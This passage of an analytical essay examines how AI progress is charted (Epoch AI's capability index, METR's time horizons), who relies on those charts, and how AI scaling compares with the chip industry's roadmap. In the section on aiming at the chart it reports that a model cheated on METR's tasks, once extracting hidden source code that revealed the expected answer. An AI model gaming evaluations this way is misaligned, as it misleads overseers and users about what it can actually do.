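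By this measure, progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose 90 percent faster from April 2024 on than in the two years before. METR's measure showed a smaller acceleration of 40 percent in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked the result by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and testing how well each predicted later models. Three of four measures showed an acceleration. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

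The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests labs have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Its data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

The index separates two kinds of scaling that investors might otherwise confuse. OpenAI's very large pretrained model, GPT-4.5, scored 137. Its reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, scored 142, and their uncertainty ranges did not overlap. Anyone following the index could have seen that the largest pretraining runs alone no longer produced the best results. In November 2026, the highest score in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* was GPT-6 Astra's 166.

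### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in a unit that needs less explanation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

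METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on each task six times and fits a curve for its chance of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

In this formula, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and k is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50 percent chance of success when t equals h. If k were 0.7, a model with a five-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human about an hour and a quarter.

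A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always completed about a third and always failed another third.

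METR's first time-horizon chart, from March 2025, showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
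| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The choice of tasks noticeably changed the figure for recent years, as GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent. The choice of period matters even more. Over two years, the horizon grows 13-fold at the rate in the first row and about 300-fold at the rate in the last row.

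On November 20, 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year.

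### Who uses the figures

Forecasters clearly use these datasets. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra extended METR's time-horizon trend and guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised that forecast in March, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (Greenblatt, 2025) also used METR's data, to rule out a faster scenario. Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but the measured horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, with no very large jumps.

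Energy researchers use Epoch's compute data for planning studies. The Electric Power Research Institute, which electric utilities largely fund, worked with Epoch on a 2025 forecast that the largest training runs would each need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The forecast combines growth in compute with gains in chip efficiency, so a utility that relies on it also assumes the compute trend will continue.

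Lawmakers have written training-compute thresholds into AI laws. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 was already above the European threshold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 17 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many more models. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning used Epoch's data in 2025 to forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

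Both laws require developers to calculate their own compute totals, and neither depends on Epoch's database. The thresholds therefore show that lawmakers accept compute as a rough measure of a model's importance, but they are weaker evidence that any particular dataset influenced lawmakers' decisions. The European Commission can change its threshold, and California's technology department must regularly review the state's definitions. Officials who want to revise the thresholds will need trend data like Epoch's.

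Many other references to the charts are only citations. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. In a January 2026 essay, *2026: This is AGI*, Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, extended METR's seven-month doubling years into the future. The essay shows what investors were telling one another, but not that they would have invested less without the chart.

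*How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, makes the strongest claim. It reports that Wall Street investors study METR's chart closely, that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips hoping to continue the curve. The article does not name a company that set its budget by the chart, or an executive who describes doing so.

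There is little evidence that public datasets influence what labs buy. Labs do take METR's measurements seriously when evaluating models. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and in November 2026 it compared its models' performance on employees' tasks with their performance on METR's. But a lab deciding on a training run has better information in its own loss curves and revenue. METR's chart also can't have started the rapid growth in compute, which had been under way for years when the chart appeared in March 2025.

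The charts may matter more to people outside the labs, who have less private information. A pension fund can't inspect a lab's small training runs, but its managers can look at METR's chart and assume that other investors have seen it too. If the managers expect those investors to fund the next round, they have a reason to join even if they are unsure of the technology. In Morris and Shin's model, investors in this situation put too much weight on the public number.

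### Only the leading models count

METR and Epoch usually draw their trends through models that beat all earlier ones when they appeared. These trends show what the best public model can do, but they leave out disappointing releases. More frequent releases can also make progress look faster, because each small improvement appears as soon as it exists.

Epoch tested for this by preparing its data in four ways. One included all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and two others corrected for how often labs released models. The acceleration appeared in all four, though none can include models that labs decided not to release.

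METR also warns that its record is incomplete. It has limited staff and prioritizes some models over others, and as of May 2026 it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A missing estimate therefore gives outsiders little evidence about whether a model was disappointing.

### No natural unit

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that neither chart measures capability on a scale with equal steps. The same few years look like steady progress on Epoch's index and explosive growth in METR's hours, but Lewis considers the charts nearly the same picture with a different vertical axis. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would be larger than all AI progress before Opus 4.5. Epoch's index avoids this result, but its equal steps come from the curve Epoch chose to convert scores into capability,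 and other curves would fit the scores about as well.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a related problem by dropping the assumption that a task gets harder for models by the same amount each time the time it takes humans doubles. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this range between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of their apparently fast progress may come from the scale. But horizons kept growing after that, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling about every 3.7 months.

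The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizon lengths themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while treating the human times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

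People can still coordinate around an imperfect unit of measurement, because they only need to agree that the trend is upward and know that others think so too. The unit is much less useful for estimating what the next tenfold increase in compute will earn.

### When the tests run out

Tests measure AI models less precisely once the models can complete most of the tasks. When METR evaluated Opus 4.6, so few tasks were still too hard for it that the 95 percent range for the length of task it could complete ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

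The November update extended the range, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates too. Having several experts each spend a week on every task would be expensive. The chart is therefore least certain at its right-hand end, the part investors most want to extrapolate from.

### Aiming at the chart

A measure that people watch can also become a target. Epoch notes that its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so labs can easily train for them. Gregory Lewis adds that test designers followed the labs in this direction. Many of the tests added to the index from 2024 on reward reasoning, and they separate models more sharply than the older tests. METR's longer tasks may do the same. Both accelerations of 2024 could then come from the choice of tests, which would make each weaker evidence for the other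 than it seems. The flat WeirdML result fits this explanation and Epoch's equally well.

Models sometimes cheat to raise their scores. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR checks for cheating with automatic searches and human reviewers, but it found that the model's measured time horizon still depended heavily on how cheating attempts were counted.

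Models do much worse on less tidy work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's first study, no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. METR answers that success on messy tasks was lower but improved at a similar rate. Newsroom America (2026) reports that in the November update, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch tried six models on its own employees' work. None met its standard for staff, including the two at the top of its index.

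*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons that Naam derived from the public charts with those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At 80 percent reliability, the horizons from the charts were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, so the charts implied nearly nine hours for OpenAI and just over six for Google.

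Part of this gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a task, while the internal figures may refer to experienced employees. Gregory Lewis notes that METR's engineers were about ten times faster than such newcomers on work from METR's own code, so this difference alone could account for much of the gap. It would not explain why the gap, by Naam's calculation, roughly tripled between June and October.

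Labs have good reasons to train models for programming regardless of METR's chart, since customers pay for it and labs use it in their own research. This makes it hard to say how much of the rise on the chart was caused by the chart itself. To the extent that labs choose training tasks to resemble METR's, the chart is performative in MacKenzie's sense, because using the measure makes the trend it describes more likely to continue. Investors who treat the trend as a forecast of useful work in general would then be relying on progress that is partly specific to METR's tests.

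## How this differs from the semiconductor industry's roadmap

METR and Epoch AI chart trends in what AI labs have already done, but no lab has promised to continue them. Chipmakers, by contrast, kept a written plan from 1992 to 2016 of the technology they would need and the year they would need it. People who call scaling laws self-fulfilling often have the chip industry in mind. The essay *Of Silicon Valley, AI, and the Laws of Infinite Growth* presents the scaling law as the successor to Moore's law and calls both "lore", a folk belief that suits an industry devoted to growth.

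### How Moore's law became a requirement

Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who study how expectations shape technology, gave the best-known account of Moore's law as a social process in a 1998 book chapter, *Expectations in Technological Developments*. It builds on van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), in which he argued that promises about a technology turn into requirements. Someone predicts what a technology will do, others plan around it, and engineers then have to meet the prediction because falling short counts as failure.

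The blog post *Cornelis Disco, Barend van der Meulen* (2009), named after the editors of the book containing the chapter, applies this argument to chips in detail. Companies judged their own and their rivals' progress against what Moore's law predicted for that year. A laboratory that seemed likely to fall short put in extra effort, sometimes with the help of government subsidies. Makers of calculators and compact disc players used the law to decide whether to develop products for chips that didn't exist yet, so the chips had customers when they arrived.

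Economists have described the same process. Flamm's *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004) calls Moore's law through the 1980s a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism". Memory chip companies introduced a new generation every three years. Flamm thinks this schedule probably wouldn't have been the most profitable for a company whose rivals moved more slowly, but each company kept to it because it expected the others to. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody writes that even the heads of chip companies were largely locked in, because they believed their competitors and collaborators were.

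All this happened before the industry had a common plan. Moore's company, Intel, also needed other companies to develop new materials and equipment in time. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), this is why Moore and his closest associates promoted the law so heavily and later established the roadmaps.

### A plan with dates and colors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, produced the first roadmap in 1992. One of its early tables, reproduced in *International Technology Roadmaps*, listed targets at three-year intervals for the smallest feature on a chip, from 0.5 micrometers in 1992 to 0.10 in 2007. It also listed targets for memory capacity, chip size and the cost of processing a square centimeter of silicon, which was to fall from $4.00 to $3.50.

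Associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the plan became the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS). The 2009 edition describes sixteen working groups, which covered areas such as lithography (printing circuits with light), packaging and testing. Their members came from chipmakers, equipment and materials suppliers, universities and government research organizations. They published a full edition every other year, corrected the tables in between, and looked 15 years ahead. The 2009 edition projected that half the spacing between neighboring metal lines in one kind of memory chip would shrink from 52 nanometers that year to 22.5 in 2016 and 8.9 in 2024.

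The roadmap's tables used colors to show how confident the working groups were. One color meant that manufacturers had a solution and were improving it, yellow meant that they knew of one but had to develop it further, and red meant that nobody knew how to manufacture the component. Engineers called a column of red entries the "Red Brick Wall". The red numbers were warnings and "should not be interpreted as 'targets'", because some might never be achieved. An ITRS summary from the early 2000s reported that most of the red areas were within five years.

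The 2009 edition of the semiconductor roadmap acknowledges that the roadmap was partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies had measured each other against it and it had given research a direction. It also stresses that taking part did not commit any company to the targets.

The strongest evidence that the roadmap changed anything comes from the 1990s. A new generation of manufacturing equipment typically halved the area of each component on a chip. If the cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed the same, the cost of a component halved too. Flamm calculates that a new generation every three years lowers the cost by 21 percent a year, and a new generation every two years by 29 percent. After 12 years, a component would cost a sixteenth of the original amount at the slower pace and a sixty-fourth at the faster one. In the mid-1990s, the industry moved from the three-year cycle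 to the two-year cycle, and the roadmap set the faster pace as its target. The roadmap's 1992 table had planned for 0.18-micrometer features in 2001, but chipmakers reached that size in 1999.

Flamm doesn't claim to know how much of this the roadmap caused. Coordinating the research may have helped, or suppliers may have sped up only because a large group of customers announced that the cycle would be faster. The second explanation would make the roadmap a self-fulfilling forecast in the strict sense. American chipmakers also faced stronger competition in those years and might have hurried anyway. Still, a change of pace is hard to reconcile with the view, which Mody attributes to the writer Kevin Kelly, that Moore's law is inherent in the materials and people can do little to accelerate it.

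The 1999 edition of the roadmap called for a return to the slower cycle, but the industry released the next generation in 2001, again after two years. A written target could apparently help companies speed up together, but not slow down when each expected its rivals to keep going.

### The two industries compared

| | Chip industry under the ITRS | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the plan | Working groups of chipmakers, suppliers and researchers from five regions | Each lab, for itself |
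| Targets or extrapolation | Dated targets, worked out backward from Moore's law | Extrapolation from small training runs and past models |
| How far ahead | 15 years | Usually the next model or two, though Anthropic's contracts and leases run to 2045 |
| What suppliers learn | The technical requirements for each step, the same for everyone | Quantities, prices and delivery dates, in private contracts |
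| What outsiders can see | All the tables | Finished models, some test results, and commitments that the law makes companies disclose |
| How failure becomes visible | A red entry, often years in advance | A missed loss forecast, a late data center or a weak model |
| US legal cover for joint planning | The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 | The same law, but no joint technical plan for it to protect |

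The difference in the second row of the table explains much of the rest. The working groups started with the chip that Moore's law predicted for a given year and asked what the industry would have to invent to make it, whereas a lab starts with the compute it expects to have and calculates the loss it should reach. The scaling formula represents compute only as a number of operations, C, so it doesn't show whether anyone can build enough memory chips or power plants to perform them.

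Chipmaking also needs a common plan more than AI training does. Making a chip takes many steps, and a change to one usually affects the steps before and after it. A different company may supply the equipment for each step, and these companies can't see much of each other's work. Mody argues that they therefore needed a shared target. An AI lab can change its data mixture, network design and training method largely on its own. It mainly needs outsiders for chips, buildings and electricity, which it can order.

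### What AI labs have instead

Suppliers can get some of the planning information from contracts that they would get from a roadmap. When Anthropic leases TPU systems from Broadcom, Broadcom learns how much equipment it has to deliver and when, and it can place orders with its own suppliers. The contract is binding, unlike a roadmap target, but it covers only one lab and a product that Broadcom and Google already know how to design. A maker of lithography machines can't use it to work out which features its machines should be able to print in ten years.

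The labs still rely on the chip industry's planning for hardware. Nvidia tells its customers which chips it plans to sell over the next few years, and in March 2025 it presented a schedule through 2028. The engineers' association IEEE publishes a successor to the ITRS. The labs may therefore not need their own hardware roadmap, as long as the chip industry's roadmap suits them.

Labs use investor presentations to justify their need for money, so they write more about the expected rewards than about the unsolved problems. The main exception is a prospectus. The risk factors in Anthropic's are perhaps AI's closest equivalent to the semiconductor roadmap's red entries, but companies write risk factors to protect themselves against lawsuits. They usually don't give a deadline for solving the problem or name the supplier who should be working on it.

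Public charts of AI progress, such as METR's, give everyone the same numbers, as the ITRS tables did. However, the people who draw them are not responsible for keeping the trend going. The ITRS tables also marked a target in red when no one knew how to manufacture it, though the editors warned that readers tended to treat every number, even the red ones, as "on the road to sure implementation". An extension of METR's line has no such marking, so it looks the same whether or not anyone knows how to continue the trend.

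Leaderboards may have done more than any of these to coordinate research methods. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits much of the progress in AI to researchers who share data and code and compete on public tests. A researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes and build on whatever worked. In Donoho's view, this process also committed the field to deep learning. A neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest in 2012, and money and people then went into similar networks. Donoho argues that a quite different design could have matched AlexNet's gain and might have attracted the same investment if someone had entered it. The contest gave the field a direction without a written plan. But leaderboards work best when code and data are open, and the largest labs now keep most of theirs secret.

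Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint organization, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The members use it to develop common safety practices, fund research on testing models, and exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, but not to set targets for compute or loss or to tell suppliers what to build.

### Legal cover for joint planning

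Competitors who plan technology together risk an antitrust suit. In the United States, private plaintiffs who win such a case can normally collect three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 limited them to their actual losses, plus interest and costs, if the conduct falls within a joint research venture that the companies have reported to the government. U.S. law also requires courts to judge these ventures by whether they are reasonable, considering their effects on competition, instead of treating them as automatically illegal.

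According to the Department of Justice, this second protection is automatic, while the limit on damages applies only if the companies file a notification. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and, in 2004, to organizations that develop technical standards. Flamm thinks the Act "undoubtedly played an important role" in making the roadmap possible, since it covered SEMATECH, the research consortium that ran the American version.

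AI labs could probably use the same law for a joint research program, so the law doesn't explain why they have no roadmap. Secrecy and rivalry are more likely reasons. A chipmaker that told its suppliers what it would need in ten years revealed little about its current products and got better equipment in return. A lab that disclosed its scaling curves would help its competitors and might get nothing back.

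The law doesn't protect competitors who exchange price, cost or sales information that their research doesn't require, and a plan for how much compute each lab will buy would come close to such an exchange. Flamm warned in 2004 that governments might have to reconsider where cooperation on the chip roadmap ended and collusion began, since a group that sets the pace of technology can also agree to slow it. AI companies have already faced an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down, though they have no common technical plan.

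### What the labs lose and gain without a plan

Without a roadmap, no group has the job of finding the component that will run short and getting someone to work on it. Outsiders try, with mixed results. In *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), Sarah Constantin pointed out that the speed of moving data to and from standard memory had grown 30-fold in 20 years, while the speed of calculation had grown 90,000-fold. If memory kept improving at that rate, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030 unless labs let the time spent moving data more than double. Labs passed that limit within about two years. Constantin had mentioned possible ways around it, such as stacking memory chips and rewriting programs to use memory less often.

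A working group could have made the same mistake, and many red entries in the ITRS were problems its members expected to solve eventually. But the group would have included people from memory companies, who knew what they were developing, and it would have had to revisit the entry in the next edition. A lab or investor who read Constantin's article in 2023 had no comparable way to find out whether the limit was real. Labs may learn of a compute shortage only when they try to buy, and short-term compute can be expensive, as it was for Anthropic in 2026.

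AI labs can change course without their competitors' agreement. When OpenAI's pretraining stalled, the company could turn to reinforcement learning with the same kinds of chips. The ITRS also changed from 2001 on, when its editors added chapters on new devices and materials as shrinking components alone became less productive. But these changes went through committees, and a chipmaker that adopted a new approach on its own might have found that nobody sold the equipment for it.

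A shared roadmap can also spread a mistake to every company that follows it. If the labs had written one in 2021, they would probably have used Kaplan's mistaken ratio of parameters to text, and suppliers might have designed hardware for unnecessarily large models. DeepMind corrected the ratio by running its own experiments. A working group that pooled the labs' small training runs might have found the error sooner, but its members would also have had a reason to defend the plan they had published.

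### A forecast without a date

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that scaling laws, unlike Moore's law, don't include dates. In 1965, Moore predicted a chip with about 65,000 components by 1975, so anyone could check in 1975 whether the industry was late. A scaling law only gives the loss that a lab will reach if it uses a certain amount of compute, and it would still be correct if nobody used that much for 20 years. Companies can't fall behind such a forecast, so a scaling law by itself can't put pressure on them as Moore's law did.

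The dates in Moore's forecast changed over time. In 1975, he calculated that finer features, larger chips and better designs had together multiplied the number of components by about 65,000 since 1960. He expected design improvements to contribute at most another factor of four, so he slowed the forecast from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years. Memory chips then did better, and the press settled on 18 months. Mollick (2006) describes a succession of different laws, which makes the law's famous accuracy less impressive. But companies had a date to plan for at any given time, even if it later changed.

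The dates in AI's roadmap come from the trend in compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 49 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch estimates it has, that takes about two and a half years. If compute only doubles each year, it takes more than five and a half, and if labs stop scaling, it never happens. A lab can therefore be late only relative to an assumption about spending.

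The compute trend is the right counterpart to Moore's law. Labs see their rivals' data centers and contracts, expect larger models to follow, and build more themselves, much as memory chip companies kept to a three-year cycle because they expected others to. This resembles the chip industry of the 1970s and 1980s, before it had a roadmap, more than the industry that wrote the ITRS. The compute trend is also a less specific guide than Moore's law, from which a memory company could work out which chip it had to have ready in three years. A lab can estimate from the compute trend roughly how much its rivals will spend, but not what their models will be able to do.

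## Whether belief or technical opportunity drives the trend

The memory chip companies' three-year cycle would soon have ended if smaller components hadn't worked. AI labs also need a technology that improves with scale, and people willing to pay for it before they know what it will earn. Theories of why loss follows a power law help us judge how much the technology contributes. We can also look at what labs did before 2020, when no one had published a scaling law for large language models.

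### Why loss follows a power law

Researchers have proposed several explanations of the scaling relation, and none of them depends on what anyone expects.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, start from the geometry of the data. A photograph could in principle be any pattern of colored dots, but real photographs vary in far fewer ways. We can picture them as points on a surface with d dimensions inside a much larger space. A network divides this surface into regions and makes a simple prediction in each one. More parameters allow more regions, which can then be smaller. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions, so the width shrinks only as N^(−1/d). If the network draws a straight line across each region, its error grows with the square of the width. The loss grows with the square of that error, which gives

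$$L(N) - E \propto N^{-4/d}$$

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) had already derived this exponent in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. OpenAI's first scaling paper put the exponent for parameters at about 0.076, which would imply that text has about 53 dimensions. The prediction worked well when researchers trained networks to imitate other networks and could choose the data's dimension themselves, but the match was less clear for image classifiers. Bahri and colleagues found that changing the images changed the exponent, while merging categories into broader ones did not, which fits the idea that the exponent comes from the data.

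Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, instead treat knowledge as a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A network learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the k-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1). A network that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs a later one, so

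$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\, n^{\alpha}}$$

If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and the loss follows a power law in N. If the exponent α is 0.1, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,000 times as many skills. Michaud and colleagues tested this idea on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each task abruptly, but the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly.

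The predictions fit real language models less well. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. The theoretical model also predicts that the exponent for data should be α/(α+1). DeepMind's original constants for Chinchilla give 0.25, fairly close to the fitted 0.28, but the corrected constants give 0.26, well below the fitted 0.37.

A third explanation is that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more concepts, in a few thousand dimensions. It therefore stores them in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition, and the overlaps cause errors. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) show in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that when the overlap is strong, the resulting loss is inversely proportional to the network's width. This held in their small test model for several quite different distributions of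 how often concepts appear, and four families of open language models behaved similarly. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, its parameter count N grows roughly as the cube of the width. The loss should then fall as N^(−1/3), which is close to the exponent of 0.34 that DeepMind found.

These theories disagree about where the power law comes from, and none has clearly won. However, similar regularities appear in fields where companies aren't spending billions to extend a trend. When AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, plays Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of board positions follow a power law, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). Models of molecules also follow power laws, with an exponent of about 0.54 for data in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025). The confidence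 of AI investors is unlikely to have produced either result.

### Compute was growing before 2020

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase in about five years. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found somewhat slower growth. Compute had doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. From late 2015, companies also trained a separate group of much larger models, whose compute doubled about every ten months.

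The scaling laws of 2020 therefore can't have started the compute trend. But researchers believed in scale before anyone published those laws. In a 2018 analysis, OpenAI observed that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many areas. It attributed the growth in compute mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

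In 2018, the hardware for the largest training runs still cost less than $10 million. A big company could spend that because its last result was good, without a view on the next ten years, so labs that planned only their next run could have produced much of the early growth.

OpenAI later extended the data back to 1959 and found that "AI winters", when interest and funding collapsed, had little effect on the compute researchers used. Compute doubled about every two years throughout, roughly in line with Moore's law. Researchers mostly used whatever computers were available, even as expectations for AI rose and fell.

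That is no longer enough, because if the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, budgets must still grow about 3.5-fold a year for training compute to grow fivefold. Compute spending is growing at a similar rate, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Someone has to approve each increase, so belief plays a much larger role than it did in 1990.

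Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs nearly stopped before the scaling laws appeared. Sevilla and colleagues cite a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system released two and a half years earlier. GPT-4 followed less than three years after GPT-3 and used about 66 times its compute. The published curves may have restarted the trend, but this comparison starts from AlphaGo Zero, which used an unusually large amount of compute for a Go-playing system. Language models grew quickly between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, and Sevilla and colleagues warn that the apparent slowdown among large models may be noise.

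### OpenAI's early bet

Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and Google had far more chips than OpenAI. Yet OpenAI was the first to scale transformers up aggressively. Because both companies had access to the same published technology, this comparison is better evidence of the effect of belief than any trend line.

Emails between OpenAI's founders show that Ilya Sutskever changed his mind about the importance of computing power. In February 2016, he wrote that the field lacked key ideas and that massive clusters of computers were well worth having but played "a less important role". By June 2017, he attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. OpenAI (2024) published some of the founders' emails while one of them, Elon Musk, was suing the company. It wanted to show that Musk had known how much money it needed, so it had little reason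 to include emails suggesting that it needed less.

Sutskever had technical reasons. It had recently become possible to use hundreds of chips on a single experiment, and OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 kept improving with more training. In July, he proposed going from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, with up to $12 million in capital spending, and then increasing hardware spending exponentially every year. He estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 graphics chips.

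So the belief came from evidence but went far beyond it. The same email predicted that robotics would be completely solved within three years, but it wasn't. It also promised that by the end of August the team would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a network, but that didn't happen either.

In January 2018, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described the "credible path" as programs that compete against one another in simulated worlds, so OpenAI's original bet was also not on language. Its founders were convinced that compute mattered before they knew which kind of model to use it for. Karen Hao's profile of the company, *The messy secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, appeared in February 2020, a month after the scaling laws were published. It describes OpenAI as committed almost entirely to the view that existing techniques only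 needed scaling and assembling, whereas most researchers thought the field would also need some new ideas.

This conviction changed how OpenAI was organized. In another account of the period, OpenAI's leaders write that in early 2017 they realized they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise as a nonprofit. They created a for-profit company in 2019. A lab with no view about the long run would probably not have changed its legal structure to pay for computers it couldn't yet use.

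Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has since said that Google "underinvested" after publishing the transformer and "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute". Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* also quotes him as saying that the company was too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things". That is a separate reason, because a company can fully trust the scaling curve and still not want to release a chatbot that might embarrass it. Brin was also speaking years later, when it was clear that OpenAI's bet had succeeded.

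Reactions to GPT-3 suggest that many researchers did doubt scaling. Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that many scoffed at the model as a waste of compute for moderate gains in test scores. Half a year later, after people had tried it, some of those researchers called its success obvious. Gwern still considered scaling a minority view in 2022 and expected the largest companies to keep their models from the public for fear of bad publicity. In a later note, Gwern calls that expectation the most important wrong prediction in the essay, because ChatGPT's popularity panicked those companies into changing course.

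Google had already trained PaLM, with about eight times GPT-3's compute, before ChatGPT appeared. On this evidence, OpenAI's belief in scaling put it about two years ahead of Google. Without OpenAI, Google might have taken longer, since its researchers had seen GPT-3 work before they built PaLM.

### Inventing what makes scaling pay

Belief can also affect which methods researchers develop. Those who expect models to grow have a reason to work on methods that become more useful as models grow. Scaling then works better, partly because researchers expected it to.

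*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. Suppose a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab that planned to stay at the smaller scale would put little effort into it, while a lab that expected to reach the larger one would spend years making it work.

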